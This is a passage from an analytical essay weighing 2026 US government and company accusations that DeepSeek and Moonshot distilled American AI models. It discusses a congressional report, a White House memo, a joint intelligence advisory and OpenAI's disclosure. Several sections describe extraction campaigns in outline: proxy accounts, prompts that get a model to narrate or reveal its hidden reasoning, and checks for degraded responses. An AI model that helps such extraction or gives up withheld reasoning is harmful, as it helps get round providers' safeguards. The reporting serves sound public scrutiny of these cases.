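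The committee's summary appeared in an April 2026 report on how China obtains American AI technology. Most of the report concerns chips and the machines that make them. Distillation is the seventh of its eight findings, and the part about DeepSeek consists almost entirely of earlier claims. The committee repeated its 2025 judgment of "highly likely", quoted OpenAI's letter again, and added a sentence or two each from OpenAI's memo, Anthropic and Google.

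The committee's own findings were about resellers. It described a Chinese market in which one wholesaler supplied more than 70 smaller operators and handled over $1 million of API use a day, and another company advertised "model distillation training" as a use for its service. This makes it more credible that a Chinese developer could get steady access to American models, but DeepSeek was not among the several large customers of these businesses that the committee named.

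The same evidence can easily look like more than it is when several documents repeat it. The committee cited its 2025 report as having "documented" DeepSeek's distillation, although that report relied on OpenAI's letter and on meetings with American companies. Just Security, which publishes legal analysis, similarly listed Anthropic's disclosure alongside Microsoft's observations from 2024 and Sacks's claim of "substantial evidence". Microsoft had been watching OpenAI's API, and Sacks had indicated that OpenAI held the evidence. So all of this evidence except Anthropic's traces back to activity on OpenAI's platform.

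The committee called DeepSeek's techniques "unlawful" in 2025 but was more careful about the law in 2026. It explained that it was using "steal" in a broad strategic sense, and that some of the conduct in that part of the report exploits "newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly". It also asked Congress to define adversarial distillation as a kind of controlled technology transfer, and its proposed definition would cover a simple breach of terms of service. The request suggests that distillation was not already plainly illegal.

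It also wanted the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. American companies would then need a licence to supply them, which the government would refuse by default. In the same report, it cited press accounts, confirmed by an unnamed official, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Such chips could explain much of DeepSeek's later progress without any help from Claude or ChatGPT.

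### The White House memo

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CNAS (2026) gives the memo's formal name as National Security and Technology Memorandum 4.

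Kratsios wrote that the US government "has information indicating" that these campaigns were under way, according to a Financial Times passage that PC Gamer quoted. Like Sacks in January 2025, he did not describe the evidence in the passages journalists quoted.

Kratsios's language suggests that at least some of his information came from Anthropic. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes him referring to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported about 24,000 accounts and used the same phrase, "industrial-scale campaigns". The government may also have had its own intelligence, but the quoted passages contain nothing beyond what the companies had already published.

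The quoted passages don't mention DeepSeek. TechRadar reported that the State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. Anthropic had named the same three companies. By the end of April, Congress, the White House and the State Department had all endorsed the general accusation, but none of them had published a new fact about what DeepSeek took from OpenAI.

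### What the September advisory says about DeepSeek

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the advisory as the government's most detailed public account so far.

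The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run "an organized distillation campaign" since at least late 2024 to make synthetic training data for its models, including R1. They stated this as fact, without the qualifier "highly likely" that the committee had used. Their statement is the clearest official support for the suspicion that Bloomberg reported in January 2025, and the starting date fits the traffic Microsoft saw in autumn 2024.

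The agencies listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 and V3.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear | Possibly |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
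| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

OpenAI has not sold models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The agencies' dates also conflict with the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was distilled, because that model had not been released by the middle of 2025.

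The most charitable reading is that "R1 and V3" covers whole families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 and V3.2 later that year, and some of the newer American models could have contributed to those. The end date would still be wrong. Whoever drafted the list may have merged several periods into one, so the error doesn't mean that the agencies' evidence is bad. But a reader can't use the list to tell which American model contributed to which DeepSeek model.

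For the original R1, that leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative. The list doesn't include o1 or o1-preview, the models whose reasoning OpenAI said DeepSeek had replicated. It may be incomplete, and the agencies wrote that DeepSeek sought reasoning capabilities. But as it stands, the list is much more consistent with Lambert's view that DeepSeek probably used text from OpenAI's chat models somewhere in its training than with the claim that R1 learned to reason from o1.

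The list of skills supports the same conclusion. According to the agencies, DeepSeek sought help with legal work, question answering, creative and occupational writing, agentic functions, coaching and data for fine-tuning. One item, writing with the help of chain-of-thought drafts, explicitly involves reasoning. The list omits mathematics, for which R1 was best known, although the agencies listed it for Moonshot. These are mostly the skills of a good assistant, and in the stages after R1-Zero, R1 improved most at such skills.

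The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out "the true cost" of the distilled data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes this as the sharpest line in the document. The figure does exclude the cost of data, but what DeepSeek paid for distilled text would barely change it. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 803 million tokens would cost about $12,000, and even ten times as much text would add only about 2% to the total. The objection matters only if "true cost" means what American companies spent developing the teacher models. Caixin Global (2026) went further, taking the agencies to have disproved DeepSeek's claim that it used trivial computing power. But the agencies had objected to the missing cost of data and gave no alternative figure for computing.

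The agencies' strongest claim was that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' work rather than a supplement, which they concluded from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. They estimated that the six companies together had extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, but gave no separate figure for DeepSeek. The only figure available for DeepSeek is Anthropic's, which is small. Taken literally, the agencies' totals also imply between a few hundred and a few thousand tokens per exchange, so the lower rows of the token table above are probably too high. DeepSeek's published method, which Tunstall judged good enough given other laboratories' results, is another reason to doubt that distillation was the core of R1.

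### Whose evidence the agencies used

The agencies' passage on DeepSeek has one footnote, which cites DeepSeek's technical report for the $5.6 million figure. The passage gives no source for the campaign, the list of models or the list of skills, so readers have to infer the sources from the content.

Some of the agencies' information probably came from the companies. The Next Web reports that the agencies described prompts asking a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, and Anthropic had described DeepSeek's prompts in almost the same words in February. But no single company could have supplied everything, because the DeepSeek list includes models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and each company sees only its own traffic. Someone in the government must at least have combined several companies' reports.

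A few details in the advisory are hard to get from a provider's records. The agencies described Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, and running systems to check whether an American provider was deliberately degrading its responses. A provider might guess that such checks were happening but would rarely see them. Some of the skills on DeepSeek's list, such as "API rule-driven tasks" and "functional creation optimization", also read like labels translated from someone's internal documents, the sort of material the National Security Agency exists to obtain. This is speculation, but if it is right, the advisory contains evidence about what DeepSeek did with the text after receiving it, which no American AI company could have supplied.

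Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to keep their sources secret. They are also used to grading their confidence, and here they wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web pointed out that awareness is a much weaker claim than direction. The agencies therefore did not support Moolenaar's description of distillation as part of the Chinese Communist Party's playbook. They did not qualify their claims about DeepSeek and R1 in this way, which suggests that they were confident of them. The muddled list of models is a reason to be a little less confident than they were.

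Caixin Global asked a Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance why American companies lobby their government instead of suing. The specialist said that neither American nor Chinese law has a clear definition of distillation that a company could act on. An official advisory suits these companies because it gives them the government's endorsement without exposing their evidence to a defendant's lawyers.

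### China's reply

The Chinese embassy in Washington has responded for the government each time, in general terms. It called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and TechRadar quotes it as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". In September, Liu Chang, speaking for the embassy, rejected the advisory and portrayed it as a deliberate attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to The Next Web, which cited Bloomberg. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

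The embassy did not discuss accounts, routers or training data in the published quotations. It may well not know what DeepSeek's researchers did, so its denial is weak evidence either way. DeepSeek was far more specific when it told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The advisory doesn't directly contradict that statement, because DeepSeek could have trained R1 on GPT-4o's writing or legal answers and still have told the referees the truth about reasoning.

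DeepSeek's silence is harder to assess now than it was in 2025. The agencies' mistake over dates would be easy to challenge, and a company with a clean record might be expected to do so. But a Chinese company facing possible American sanctions may prefer to let its government reply, especially if it has used American models in any way.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Moonshot

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which details an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, OpenAI's term for the hidden record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI dated the first activity to the first week of July. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts.

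OpenAI also said that the operators had manipulated their interactions with the models so that the models reproduced reasoning they should have withheld. It said the operators had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or reached stored conversations. In January 2025, it had been unclear whether "exfiltrating" meant a break-in.

| | OpenAI on DeepSeek, 2025–26 | Anthropic on DeepSeek, February 2026 | OpenAI on Moonshot, September 2026 |
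|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | None from OpenAI; Bloomberg's sources said autumn 2024 | None | From the first week of July 2026 |
| Accounts | "Dozens", according to the House committee | No separate figure for DeepSeek | 4,000 |
| Requests | None given | Over 150,000 | 16,000 |
| Material sought | "Reasoning outputs", grades, filtered and rewritten data | Reasoning, grades, censorship-safe rewriting | Hidden reasoning |
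| Basis for naming the company | Not explained | Metadata traced to individual researchers | A central group of accounts linked to Moonshot |

OpenAI's evidence was weakest on the last row. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign without offering hard evidence. So even in OpenAI's most detailed disclosure, readers have to trust the company about who was responsible.

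It is still far more than OpenAI has published about DeepSeek. OpenAI may have published less because it kept poorer records in 2024, because its lawyers advised silence about DeepSeek in particular, or because the numbers are unimpressive. It could end the speculation by publishing a table like this one for the accounts it closed in 2024.

The Moonshot case also weakens Lambert's argument that DeepSeek was very unlikely to have extracted hidden reasoning on a large scale. By 2026 somebody had attempted it with 16,000 requests, close to the 17,000 samples that Dimakis said had been enough to beat o1-preview. But the operators needed 4,000 accounts to do it, and OpenAI noticed. They also used a technique that was apparently new in 2026, so their success is weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have done to o1 in the autumn of 2024.

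### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In the latest accusation, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported on 28 October 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, the most powerful model OpenAI had released. A Reuters story, carried as Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), reported that the two companies "relied heavily" on Astra's outputs and that the DeepSeek model that benefited was V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgrade released on 17 October.

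IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) adds that the two companies turned to Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. That would make sense for a developer that uses the best teacher model it can access. The day after the report, the Thai news site RYT9 noted that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented.

All of these articles rely on The Information's anonymous sources, whom Reuters described as people with direct knowledge of the matter. How strong this evidence is depends on where the sources work, which the articles don't say. Someone at OpenAI could know about suspicious accounts but would have to infer what DeepSeek did with the text, while someone at DeepSeek could know what went into the training data, the evidence that has been missing since January 2025.

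The timing is tight but possible. OpenAI released Astra in early September, so DeepSeek had about six weeks to collect its outputs, fine-tune a model on them and release the result. That would be far too short for training a new base model, but upgrading an existing one takes much less time. Tian's finding that V4.1 Flash often calls itself ChatGPT doesn't confirm the report, because V3 was already doing the same in December 2024.

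If the report is true, it would show that DeepSeek was doing in 2026 what OpenAI had accused it of, but not that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs almost two years earlier. Such conduct would fit the memo's phrase "ongoing efforts" well.

This accusation is also easier for outsiders to test than the one about R1. Web pages collected before September 2026 can't contain Astra's text, so general web data is unlikely to explain any resemblance. If the weights of V4.1-Flash from before and after 17 October are both public, researchers could use Rawat and colleagues' method to check whether the upgrade made Astra's responses more probable than those of other leading models. Even with a clear result, they wouldn't know whether DeepSeek collected the text itself or bought it, but six weeks leaves little time for someone else to collect and sell it.
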